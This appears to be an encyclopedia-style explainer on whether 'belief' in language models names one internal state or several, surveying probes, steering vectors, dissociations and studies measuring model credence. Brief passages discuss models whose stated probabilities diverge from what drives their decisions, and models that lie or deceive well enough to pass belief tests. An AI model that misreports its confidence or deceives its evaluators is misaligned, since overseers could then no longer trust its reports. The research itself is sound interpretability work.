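# Whether words such as "belief" hide different internal states in AI models

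## What it means to say that a model believes something

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting which words come next, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers describe these models with words from psychology, writing that a model "believes" a claim, "knows" a fact or "feels" an emotion. Philosophers who discuss such words usually start with belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines as, roughly, the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. Nobody can observe that attitude directly in a person's brain, but researchers can record every number inside a language model, and "belief" could refer to several of the things they find there.

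Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". An observer who then says that the model believes Canberra is the capital could mean any of five things.

"Belief" could refer to a stored association. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed while people use it, and some of those weights link Australia to Canberra. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the layers that do most of this linking, called multi-layer perceptrons, to a switchboard whose wiring connects thousands of features. Retrieving an association takes several steps. For prompts such as "The capital of France is", *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that information about the relation (capital-of) starts to influence the answer in the model's middle layers, while information about the particular city starts to influence it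 only in the late layers.

The observer may instead mean a probability. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that a model converts each token of a prompt (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Here "Canberra" might get 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.07. But these are probabilities of words, and they can rightly differ from the facts. After "Many tourists wrongly think that the capital of Australia is", a competent predictor should favour "Sydney".

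A more demanding candidate is a representation of truth. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, the model internally tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and then uses the tag to work out what to output. There is some evidence for such tags. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reviews experiments in which truth corresponded roughly to a direction in a model's internal numbers, and others in which shifting the numbers along such a direction made the model more truthful.

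The simplest reading of "the model believes X" is that the model answers X when asked. Its answer is easy to observe, but instructions can easily change it. For example, a model told to play a confused tourist may well say that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

Finally, the observer may mean that the model is disposed to act in a certain way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. On this view, a model that runs a travel agency and has to get a client to Australia's capital would show that it believes the capital is Canberra by booking a flight there, whether or not anyone asked it about capitals.

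The observer's report is harmless when all five agree, but they do not always agree. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites work in which models' stated beliefs were inconsistent with their actions.

### The tools

Activations are the numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same. When a model reads "The capital of Australia is", each layer produces a list of numbers for the word "is", often thousands long. A question about France would produce a different list. Here, an internal state means a pattern of activations or stored weights that affects what the model does.

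A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to detect some property from the model's activations. To build a probe for truth, they might give the model several thousand sentences, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", record the activations, and train the classifier to sort the true sentences from the false using only the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person thinks a claim is true.

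A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to think carefully about what they may conclude from that. The probe may have picked up another property that happened to accompany truth in its training sentences, such as how often people write them. Or the information may be present but have little effect on the model's answers. In an experiment on true and false factual statements, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features a probe relied on could differ substantially from those that most affected the model's answer.

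Researchers test influence directly by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations to alter its behaviour. One common method is to average the activations for true sentences, subtract the average for false ones, and add a scaled version of the difference while the model writes its reply. Subtracting that vector instead might lead the model to answer "Sydney". *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have used such vectors to control honesty, harmlessness and refusal without changing the weights, but that the method is not always reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites small average effects on several datasets. A failed steering attempt is therefore weak evidence that a state has no influence.

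A readout is a way of getting an answer from a model. In the Australian example, one readout is the probability of "Canberra" as the next token, and another is the number the model gives when asked how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that Canberra is the capital. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Future* that, for a coin, a model can continue a sequence of heads and tails or state an estimate, and the two may not agree.

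A dissociation is a finding that an intervention changes one state or behaviour but not another. The idea comes from neuropsychology. If damage to one area of the brain impairs a patient's speech but spares comprehension, that is a single dissociation. It could arise simply because speaking is harder than understanding and suffers first from any damage. A double dissociation adds the reverse case. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension.

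The same reasoning applies to models. If a steering vector changed the stated answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney" while a truth probe still classified "Canberra is the capital" as true, that would be a single dissociation between the stated answer and whatever the probe measures. A second vector that reversed the probe's classification but left the stated answer unchanged would make the dissociation double. The definition in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* is stricter, requiring that one measure rise and the other fall between the same two conditions. Researchers dispute how much such dissociations prove about separate mechanisms. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 experiment in which graded damage to a small network produced crossed deficits without separate modules.

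### Role and mechanism

A state's functional role consists of its typical causes and effects, however the state is built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel and may use magnetic tape or lasers. It counts as a hard drive because a computer can put it into states that later yield the right outputs.

Belief has a role of this kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts the role's conditions into inputs, outputs and relations to other mental states. A belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia typically arises from evidence, such as an atlas. It tends to lead its holder to say so, and to book a flight to Canberra when they want to visit the capital. It also combines with other beliefs, so someone who also believes that the national parliament sits in the capital can infer that it sits in Canberra.

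A mechanism is the parts and interactions that produce a given behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the search for mechanisms as the defining aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work internally. Several mechanisms can play the same role because a role specifies only inputs and outputs. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. For example, one pupil may know by heart that seven eights are fifty-six while another adds up eights, and a teacher who sees only their answers cannot tell which method each used. Multiple realisability is a modest thesis, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cautions against confusing it with the claim that any material could play the role.

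A difference much like the one between the two pupils appears within a single small model. *MicroLens* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google, on prompts that can be completed in two steps, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and translated the model's intermediate activations into the words they favoured. On the 25 American questions that the model answered correctly, the state appeared before the capital in 92 per cent of cases, as it should if the model went from city to state to capital. For cities elsewhere in the world, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77 per cent of cases. A memorised shortcut from city to capital would produce that pattern, although the order in which words become legible is indirect evidence of how the model reached its answer.

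Mechanisms also seem to vary between models. Earlier studies had identified the MLP layers as the main site of factual recall, whereas *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the early attention layers contribute more at the point where the subject of the sentence ends. (Attention layers move information from earlier words to later ones.)

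Counting mechanisms is harder than these examples suggest. Take addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argued that networks trained on such sums learn different algorithms depending on their design. The "Clock" algorithm treats each number as an angle and adds the angles, while the "Pizza" algorithm treats the numbers as points on a circle and adds them as if they were arrows from its centre. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined trained networks from the original study. They analysed whole groups of neurons together rather than one neuron at a time, and found the same disc-shaped arrangement in both kinds of network. They concluded that both kinds implement the same algorithm.

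So whether researchers find two mechanisms can depend on the level of detail at which they look. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, there may be no answer to how many internal states the word "belief" covers until someone specifies the purpose of counting them.

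### Two views of what a belief is

Interpretivism, also called interpretationism, is the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The system's internal workings matter only to the extent that they produce this predictable behaviour.

Representationalism is the view that a belief is an internal representation that plays a certain functional role. On this view, a system could behave just as a believer would and still lack the belief, if nothing inside it represents the claim in the right way.

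The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between the two views with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. He behaves impeccably, but nobody knows what is in his head. An interpretivist can already credit him with the belief that a field goal is worth three points, while a representationalist would want to know more about what is in his head. For a language model, the two disagree about what evidence is needed. The interpretivist needs only good predictions of the model's behaviour, but the representationalist also needs probes and interventions. Both can attribute a belief even if several mechanisms produce the same pattern of behaviour, though the representationalist requires each mechanism to include a representation with the right role.

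### Three claims to keep apart

An umbrella term is one word for several states or processes that may work differently. Critics of the word "belief" may be claiming that it covers several different states, that using it misleads research, or that a particular remedy is right. People in the debate often fail to separate these claims.

Whether a word that covers several different states misleads people depends on the inferences they draw from it. "Hard drive," for example, covers devices that work on different physical principles. An office worker can ask which drive holds a file without being confused by this, but a technician who repaired all the drives in the same way would be making a mistake. The typical bad inference is what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name.

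Finding that a term is misleading doesn't settle how to fix the problem. Suppose an evaluator's probe classes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, but the model answers "Sydney", and the evaluator concludes that the model is lying. Suppose the probe had only picked up how often people write each sentence. The word "belief" contributed to the mistake because it covered both the probe's output and the internal state a model must have in order to lie. The evaluator could have prevented the error by dropping the word, by using separate words for what a probe reads and what a model sincerely asserts, or by keeping the word but not applying it to any probe that fails a test of causal influence.

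The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates three similar questions about human belief: whether anything plays the role of belief, what kind of thing plays it, and how many things do. Researchers disagree about the third question even for people. Some think religious and political convictions, which often resist evidence, are a different kind of state from ordinary belief. Others reply that they are ordinary beliefs, and that something else, such as a need to protect the ego, hides their responsiveness to evidence. Neither view by itself shows that the word "belief" has misled psychologists.

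The three claims also need different evidence. Dissociations and comparisons of mechanisms are evidence about how many states a term covers. To show that the term misleads, a critic needs an example of a wrong conclusion that somebody drew because of it, or at least one that would be easy to draw with current methods. Anyone arguing for a remedy has to weigh its benefits and drawbacks against those of the alternatives. A new vocabulary, for example, would cut researchers off from much of what philosophers and psychologists have already worked out about belief.

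### Four positions

The position closest to interpretivism treats belief as a single variable that predicts a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder infer a number from the model's answers to some prompts and test how well it predicts the answers to others. They interpret the number as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, but leave open whether interpretivism is the correct theory of belief.

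Herrmann and Levinstein propose a standard for judging whether a model's internal representations count as beliefs. A representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They allow that language models may contain nothing that qualifies.

Others would drop the term "belief". Classic eliminativism, which the philosopher Paul Churchland defended in 1981, holds that beliefs do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. Eliminativism about a term is the narrower view that a science should stop using the term because it names no useful category. Someone who holds this view can accept that a model has a stored association, a probability and the other states in the Canberra example, and deny only that grouping them as "belief" helps explain them.

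The remaining option is to keep the term and divide it into subcategories, each with its own test. Li and colleagues do this when they separate a belief's content (what it predicts now) from its weight (how many new observations that prediction counts for).

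## What current studies measure under the name "belief"

Critics of the word "belief" start with how researchers detect beliefs in language models. In one study a belief is a count of repeated answers, in another it is a ratio of probabilities, and in several it belongs to a character in a story. If these measures reflect different internal states, a finding about one may not hold for the others.

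### Repeated answers

In *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) define a model's "belief state" as its internal confidence in its own answer, whether or not the answer is right. They use this to separate factual errors that models make consistently from those they make only now and then. They ask the model each question ten times and use a second model to extract the core answer from each reply, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, of course" count as the same. They label the state confident if all ten answers match, and uncertain if the most common answer appears fewer than five times. Questions in between get no label.

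When they tried this on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, most wrong answers had low counts, but the model gave some of them repeatedly. They also trained a classifier to predict the label from the model's activations during a single reply. Across eight models, on questions people typed into Google, it scored between 0.79 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

One comparison suggests that repetition is only part of what people mean by a firm belief. Gemma-2-9b-it had to choose between its own earlier wrong answer, the correct answer and "I don't know". Even when it had given the wrong answer ten times out of ten, it chose that answer only 26 per cent of the time. Someone who firmly believed a falsehood would presumably pick it again. But the format may have confused the model, because it switched to the correct answer or "I don't know" for only 36 per cent of the wrong answers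 it had rarely repeated.

### Probabilities and ratings

Repetition measures confidence only in answers that the model volunteers. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a credence for any claim at all. They take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that amounts to agreement, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". Call the total A. They do the same for disagreement and get D. Then:

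credence in p = A / (A + D)

Suppose a model is asked about a proposition p. It gives agreeing replies a probability of 0.60, disagreeing replies 0.15, and evasions such as "As an AI, I cannot address this" the remaining 0.25. Its credence in p is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. The calculation leaves out the evasions because they carry no information about p. In practice, using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" may be close enough.

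The formula does not require a model's credences in a claim and in its negation to add up to 1. After training on contradictory text, a model could give both more than 0.5. Hofweber and colleagues would consider this irrational only if the model's training had rewarded truthfulness. They argue that the internal states of a model that has learned only to predict text are probably not beliefs, because the function of those states is to predict the text well, even if the text is false. A measured credence of 0.8 could therefore be a degree of belief in a chat assistant and something else in the model from which its developers built it.

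They report a companion experiment on a model trained from scratch on partly synthetic text, in which they could control the number of contradictions. The model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was. But when the researchers edited what the model believed, the results fell far short of how an ideal reasoner would revise its beliefs. They call their measure "revealed belief" and warn that it will fail for any model that has learned to lie. (Smolin and Wilder's credence also comes from a model's answers, but from many of them at once.)

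*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief" to mean a model's changing estimate of how well a concept fits the text it is reading. After each sentence of a short story, the researchers ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, how happy or sad the story is on a scale from 0 to 10. They average the eleven possible ratings, weighting each by its probability, and divide by ten to get a score from 0 to 1. In one story the happiness score falls when the hero tumbles into a hole, the sadness score climbs when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reverse when he rescues them. Probes predicted the scores with a typical error of 0.09, using only the model's activations for the story, before the question about happiness or sadness.

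This score differs from a credence, although both are called "belief". The score is 0.5 if the model puts all its probability on a rating of 5, "moderately sad". It is also 0.5 if the model splits its probability evenly between 0, "not sad at all", and 10, "as sad as possible". In Hofweber and colleagues' measure, 0.5 can mean only that agreement and disagreement are equally likely. Bigelow and colleagues define a belief state as a whole probability distribution, which would distinguish the two cases, but averaging it into a score discards its spread.

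### Judgements that survive reframing

A person who really believes that Surat is in India should still believe it after hearing about unrelated, made-up cities. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, test sixteen open models for this kind of stability. The statements they use are about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some are true, some are false, and some are neither, including invented statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" and statements from well-known fiction.

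They measure stability with a probe and with a prompt. For the probe, they train a classifier to separate true statements from all others, retrain it with the invented statements relabelled as true, and count how many actually true statements it now rejects. For the prompt, they place 100 invented statements before a question about whether a true statement is true, false or neither. They count the true statements that the model accepts without the invented ones but rejects with them. They call both counts retractions of belief.

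On both measures, the invented statements caused more retractions than the fictional ones in all three subject areas, but the measures ranked the areas differently. On the probe, models retracted 2.1 per cent of the true statements about cities and 32.7 per cent of those about words. On the prompt, they retracted 36.3 per cent and 21.4 per cent. Dies and colleagues point out that a model can retract only what it accepted at the start, and that models accepted more in some areas than in others. Calculated from their counts, the share of initially accepted statements that models retracted was about 2 per cent for cities, 6 per cent for medicines and 47 per cent for words on the probe, and 59, 66 and 53 per cent on the prompt. After this correction, statements about words were the least stable on the probe and the most stable on the prompt.

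The two procedures do very different things to the model, which may explain the disagreement. Retraining a probe leaves the model exactly as it was, so the probe's "retractions" reflect how close the activations for true and invented statements lie to each other. The invented statements in the prompt change what the model computes. (Even a single truth probe may draw on more than one process: *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* traces the signals of truth in a model to one pathway that depends on the question and another that depends on the answer alone.)

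Other studies treat a belief as a disposition that training creates. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained towards opposite beliefs, such as negative and positive beliefs about worth. Llama-3.1-8B trained towards the negative belief stated a need about 13 percentage points less often than when trained towards the positive one, and was about 12 points more likely to stop after being told it was wrong. The researchers infer the belief from how the model behaves, without asking whether it would agree with any particular claim.

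### Beliefs that a model attributes to other people

The word also appears in research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. In the classic test, a character called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. To predict where Maxi will look for it, a reader has to keep track of his false belief.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how models track characters' beliefs in simple stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers proposed that the model first finds the position of the right drink (first or second), then retrieves the word. To test this, they ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on another story, in which the answer was "tea" and tea was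 the first drink. They then copied the activations at the last token of that prompt into the model's run on the original story.

When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from any layer between 34 and 52, the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", which was not the answer to either question. That makes sense if those layers hold the instruction "take the first drink", because the first drink in the original story was beer. Activations copied from layers after 56 produced "tea", so those layers held the word itself. The researchers ran each test on 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly.

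A model also has to distinguish a character's belief from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". They found a few directions in the activations that hold a colour, and a separate component that selects which colour to use when a question is asked. An intervention trained to change the colour in answers about Anna's belief also shifted answers about reality, by 87 to 95 per cent of the full amount in three models. Intervening on the selecting component for questions about belief had little effect on answers about reality. The stored "blue" therefore seems to have no label marking it as Anna's belief, so finding it with a probe would not by itself show whether it represents her belief or a fact.

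The model itself does not have the belief in question in any of these cases. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) uses a small computer program to show the difference between having a belief and representing someone else's. An observer knows that a sweet box contains a pencil, while a friend has seen only the label. The program needs one variable for what is in the box and another for what the friend thinks is in it. A simpler version without the second variable has to use the observer's information for the friend too, so it predicts that the friend will guess "pencil". Three-year-olds tend to make the same mistake.

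The two variables have different functional roles. If a model represents Anna as believing that the cup is blue, this should affect its predictions about what she will say or which cup she will reach for, but not its answers about the cup's colour. Those answers would change if the model itself believed that the cup was blue. At most, the model believes that Anna believes the cup is blue, and that belief is true even though hers is false. Steele and colleagues tested only which colour the models reported, not whether the models could predict what Anna would do.

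A model's representation of what "really" happened in a story is not straightforwardly the model's own belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which probes of models' internal activations could separately read what a character believed and what an all-knowing reader would know. Shifting the activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks. But a reader who knows everything that happens in a story about chocolate in a cupboard does not therefore believe that a real cupboard contains chocolate.

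Models can mix up what a character knows with what the observer knows. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), all the models tested did best on a false-belief task when the character knew as much as the observer. That would happen if the models partly attributed the observer's knowledge to the character, as the simpler program does.

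One benchmark tests whether models recognize a user's stated belief, using prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even if X is false. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models these prompts with eighteen different expressions in place of "believe". With "believe" itself, accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

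Nguyen and Salim trace the errors to models checking whether a claim is true instead of reporting what the user thinks. When they told the models not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48 to 81 per cent for "believe" and three similar expressions. The models could evidently represent the user's belief, and many of their original errors came from answering a different question. The original scores therefore understate how well the models track beliefs.

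### Whether attributions of confidence are literally true

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers who write "the model is 75 per cent confident" generally mean it literally, which is a reason to think such differences matter. The paper argues against two other readings. If the phrase were shorthand for the probability of the next token, researchers would attribute confidence only in claims about which words follow which, but in practice they attribute it in claims about the world. If it were shorthand for a useful number extracted from the model, researchers should be content with a model that merely imitates someone whose confidence matches their accuracy. But several of them say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, which presupposes that the models have some.

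Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models do have credences, the usual techniques may fail to detect them, in which case these literal claims about models' credences would generally be false. One technique is to ask the model for a percentage. Another is to ask the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher in 40 of 100 replies about who directed *Fight Club*, this technique puts its confidence that he did at around 40 per cent. A third is to read the probability the model assigns to "True" after a statement. If a model has a single level of confidence in a statement, techniques that give different numbers cannot all be right.

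### The jingle fallacy

Psychologists have long warned of the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. Researchers have used "anxiety", for example, both for a general disposition to be anxious and for a disposition to be afraid, although measures of the two correlate only modestly. The shared name leads to error when someone assumes that a result obtained with one measure holds for the other. The same error is easy to make with measures of belief in language models, because they have different blind spots.

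| Measure | What researchers record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition (Zhang and colleagues) | How often the most common answer appears in ten tries | Claims that the model accepts but never volunteers |
| Assent (Hofweber and colleagues) | Agreement as a share of agreement and disagreement | Lies, and a habit of agreeing with whatever the question suggests |
| Concept rating (Bigelow and colleagues) | The average rating after each sentence | Whether a middling score reflects a middling story or an undecided model |
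| Reframing with a probe (Dies and colleagues) | True statements that a retrained classifier rejects | How the model would answer |
| Reframing with a prompt (Dies and colleagues) | True statements that the model rejects after reading invented ones | Information in the activations that does not reach the answer |
| Attributed belief (Prakash and colleagues) | Answers about what a character thinks | Whether the model itself accepts the claim |
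| Stated confidence (Keeling and Street) | A percentage that the model reports | Confidence that the model reports wrongly |

In an invented example, an evaluator asks a chat assistant ten times who designed a little-known bridge. It gives six different names, none more than three times, so by the repetition measure it is uncertain. The evaluator then asks, "Is it the case that Moreau designed the bridge?" The assistant gives agreeing replies a probability of 0.72 and disagreeing replies 0.08, for a credence of 0.9. The same question about Larsen also gives a credence of 0.9, although the bridge had only one designer. The assistant's training has left it inclined to agree with whatever a question suggests.

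An evaluator who treated the two measures as interchangeable might see only the 0.9 and report that the assistant firmly believes Moreau designed the bridge. A user who relied on that report would trust a name the assistant would rarely give unprompted. The repetition count better indicates whether the assistant knows the answer, while the assent measure is more useful for predicting how it will respond to a leading question.

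### One state behind several measures

A single weak belief about the bridge, combined with a habit of agreeing, would produce both results, so the example does not show that the assistant has two kinds of belief. Critics who gave each measure its own name would risk the opposite error, the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two measures capture different things because their names differ. To show that there are two states, they would need a dissociation that bias in one of the measures could not explain.

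Some measures that look very different agree. Bigelow and colleagues calculated the distances between six emotions in the model's ratings and in its activations, and the two sets of distances correlated at 0.92. But six emotions yield only fifteen distances, and the researchers had used the model's ratings to choose the sentences that represented each emotion, so some of the agreement may come from the method. Their steering experiments are better evidence that the ratings depend on those activations. Pushing the activations towards sadness raised the ratings for sadness, though it also raised the ratings for anger. If the same state also underlies the other measures, this push should make the model answer "sad" more often when asked for the story's mood, and make it more likely to agree that the story is sad.

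## The case for one term: a single degree of belief predicts what models do

If one state lies behind several measures of belief, researchers should be able to predict some of the measures from the others. For an interpretivist, successful prediction would justify attributing a single degree of belief, whatever the underlying mechanisms. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number can predict a language model's answers in this way. They found that it largely can for the strongest models in three kinds of task.

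### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel makes the philosophical argument for ignoring mechanism in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe, not on the mechanism underneath. Interpretivism is one version of it. In Schwitzgebel's version, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, to think less of the taste of a friend seen wearing them, and so on.

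He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but she is an extravert because of how she tends to act and feel. Someone with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted.

Schwitzgebel argues for a single word by imagining two friends. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different internal architecture, so we might say that he "schmelieves" it. We would want a third word for what the two have in common, because that is what we need to know when buying either of them a birthday present. We would also use this word for new acquaintances, whose architecture we do not know. Schwitzgebel expects the third word to be the most useful of the three, and suggests that "belief" has meant the same thing all along, or should have.

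The same reasoning applies to the model that seemed to find some state capitals by first identifying the state and others by a memorised shortcut. A superficialist would say that the model believed both kinds of fact, provided that it used them in the same ways. But the two mechanisms might lead to different behaviour. If someone told the model that a city had moved to another state, it might revise its answer when it went through the state but repeat the old capital when it used the shortcut. A superficialist would count that difference in dispositions as a difference in belief, but would not count the difference in mechanism alone.

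Some philosophers object that a scientific account of belief should describe the architecture that produces it. Schwitzgebel replies that such an account would be a science only of human belief, or perhaps mammalian belief. It would rule out AI systems because of how they are built, whatever else is true of them.

His own account, however, includes conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, such as surprise on learning that the belief is false. Language models may have no experiences, and a system without them could at best be a borderline believer. He proposes a substitute for AI systems, "belief*", that leaves experience out. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on the fact when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions from it,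 and keeps to it unless given evidence against it.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. He added that the situation was changing fast.

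The philosopher David Chalmers similarly attributes "quasi-beliefs" to models in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as explaining that he defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretivists define belief, but only as a stipulation. Someone who rejects interpretivism can therefore still ask whether models have quasi-beliefs, and the experiments below bear on that question too.

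### What a belief has to predict

Predictability alone does not show that a system has beliefs, since a clock is also highly predictable. Wilder adds on his blog that any behaviour can look rational if we attribute bizarre enough beliefs and preferences to the system. He concludes that a test for belief needs some standard for how a rational agent's beliefs relate to its actions.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses decision theory to derive two requirements that a model's stated probability must meet if it is the model's real belief. First, it must reflect all the information about the disease that the model's decisions use. Suppose a model gives many patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's decisions draw on information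 that the stated 30 per cent leaves out. Second, the model's choices must shift towards diagnosing the disease as its stated probability rises. The only assumption about the model's preferences is that they depend solely on what it does and whether the patient is ill.

They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. In all sixteen combinations of model and task, the decisions carried some information about the patient's condition that the stated probability did not. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama, the weakest performer, and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. The only clear case in which choices did not rise with the stated probability was Llama on one task. For the stronger models, the stated probability was a good but incomplete summary of whatever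 guided their decisions.

Yamin and colleagues stress that a model could pass both tests without believing what it reports. Passing shows only that, on the cases tested, the model behaves just as a roughly rational agent who believed it would. A model skilled enough at deception could also pass.

### Sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder build on these requirements, but treat a stated probability as only one imperfect sign of a belief. Their study covers three domains, each with 500 cases, and each case has one yes-or-no unknown. In the first domain, a model reads a patient's profile from a US national health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judges one player. In the third, it reads the materials of a social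 science experiment and judges whether one group of participants would give higher answers than another.

For every case, they ask the model sixteen separate questions. Three ask how likely a "yes" is: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a decision. One of these is plain, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other twelve spell out what would justify saying yes, in three framings with four levels each. At one level, for example, the three framings are:

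- screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least a third;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm;
- accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Someone who cared only about the average result would say yes to all three whenever they thought the chance of disease was above a third.

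Smolin and Wilder then fit a statistical model that assigns each case a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They interpret z as the language model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. The statistical model assumes that a higher z makes "yes" more likely on every question. It also assumes that the sixteen answers vary independently once z is fixed, so z must account for everything they have in common. The language model's numerical estimates set the scale of z.

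They fitted these relationships on some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the same in reverse. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, when two cases had different answers, the predictions put them in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

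For the best models, the numerical estimate alone had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. An evaluator can therefore predict how such a model will decide in these tasks by asking it for a probability. A single estimate is less predictive for weak models.

### From a degree of belief to a decision

A degree of belief does not determine a decision by itself. For the twelve decisions that spell out what would justify a yes, Smolin and Wilder use this rule:

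logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

Here a = 1 means the model says yes, and τ is the threshold the instructions imply, such as a third. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The number β measures how sharply the model responds to the gap between its belief and the threshold, and α measures any general leaning towards yes or no.

Suppose that z is 0.6 for a patient, τ is 1/3 and α is 0. The odds for z are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and the odds for τ are 0.5. The difference between the logits is the logarithm of 1.5 / 0.5, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. If β is 2, the right-hand side is about 2.20 and the odds are 9 to 1, so the model recommends screening with a probability of 0.90. If β is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.55, the odds are about 1.73 to 1, and the probability is about 0.63.

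Two models with these values of β have the same degree of belief about the patient, but one acts on it much more reliably. The rule can also describe a model that applies the wrong threshold. With β at 2 and α at −2.20, the probability of recommending screening falls to 0.5, and the model behaves as if the instructions had set the threshold at 0.6 instead of a third.

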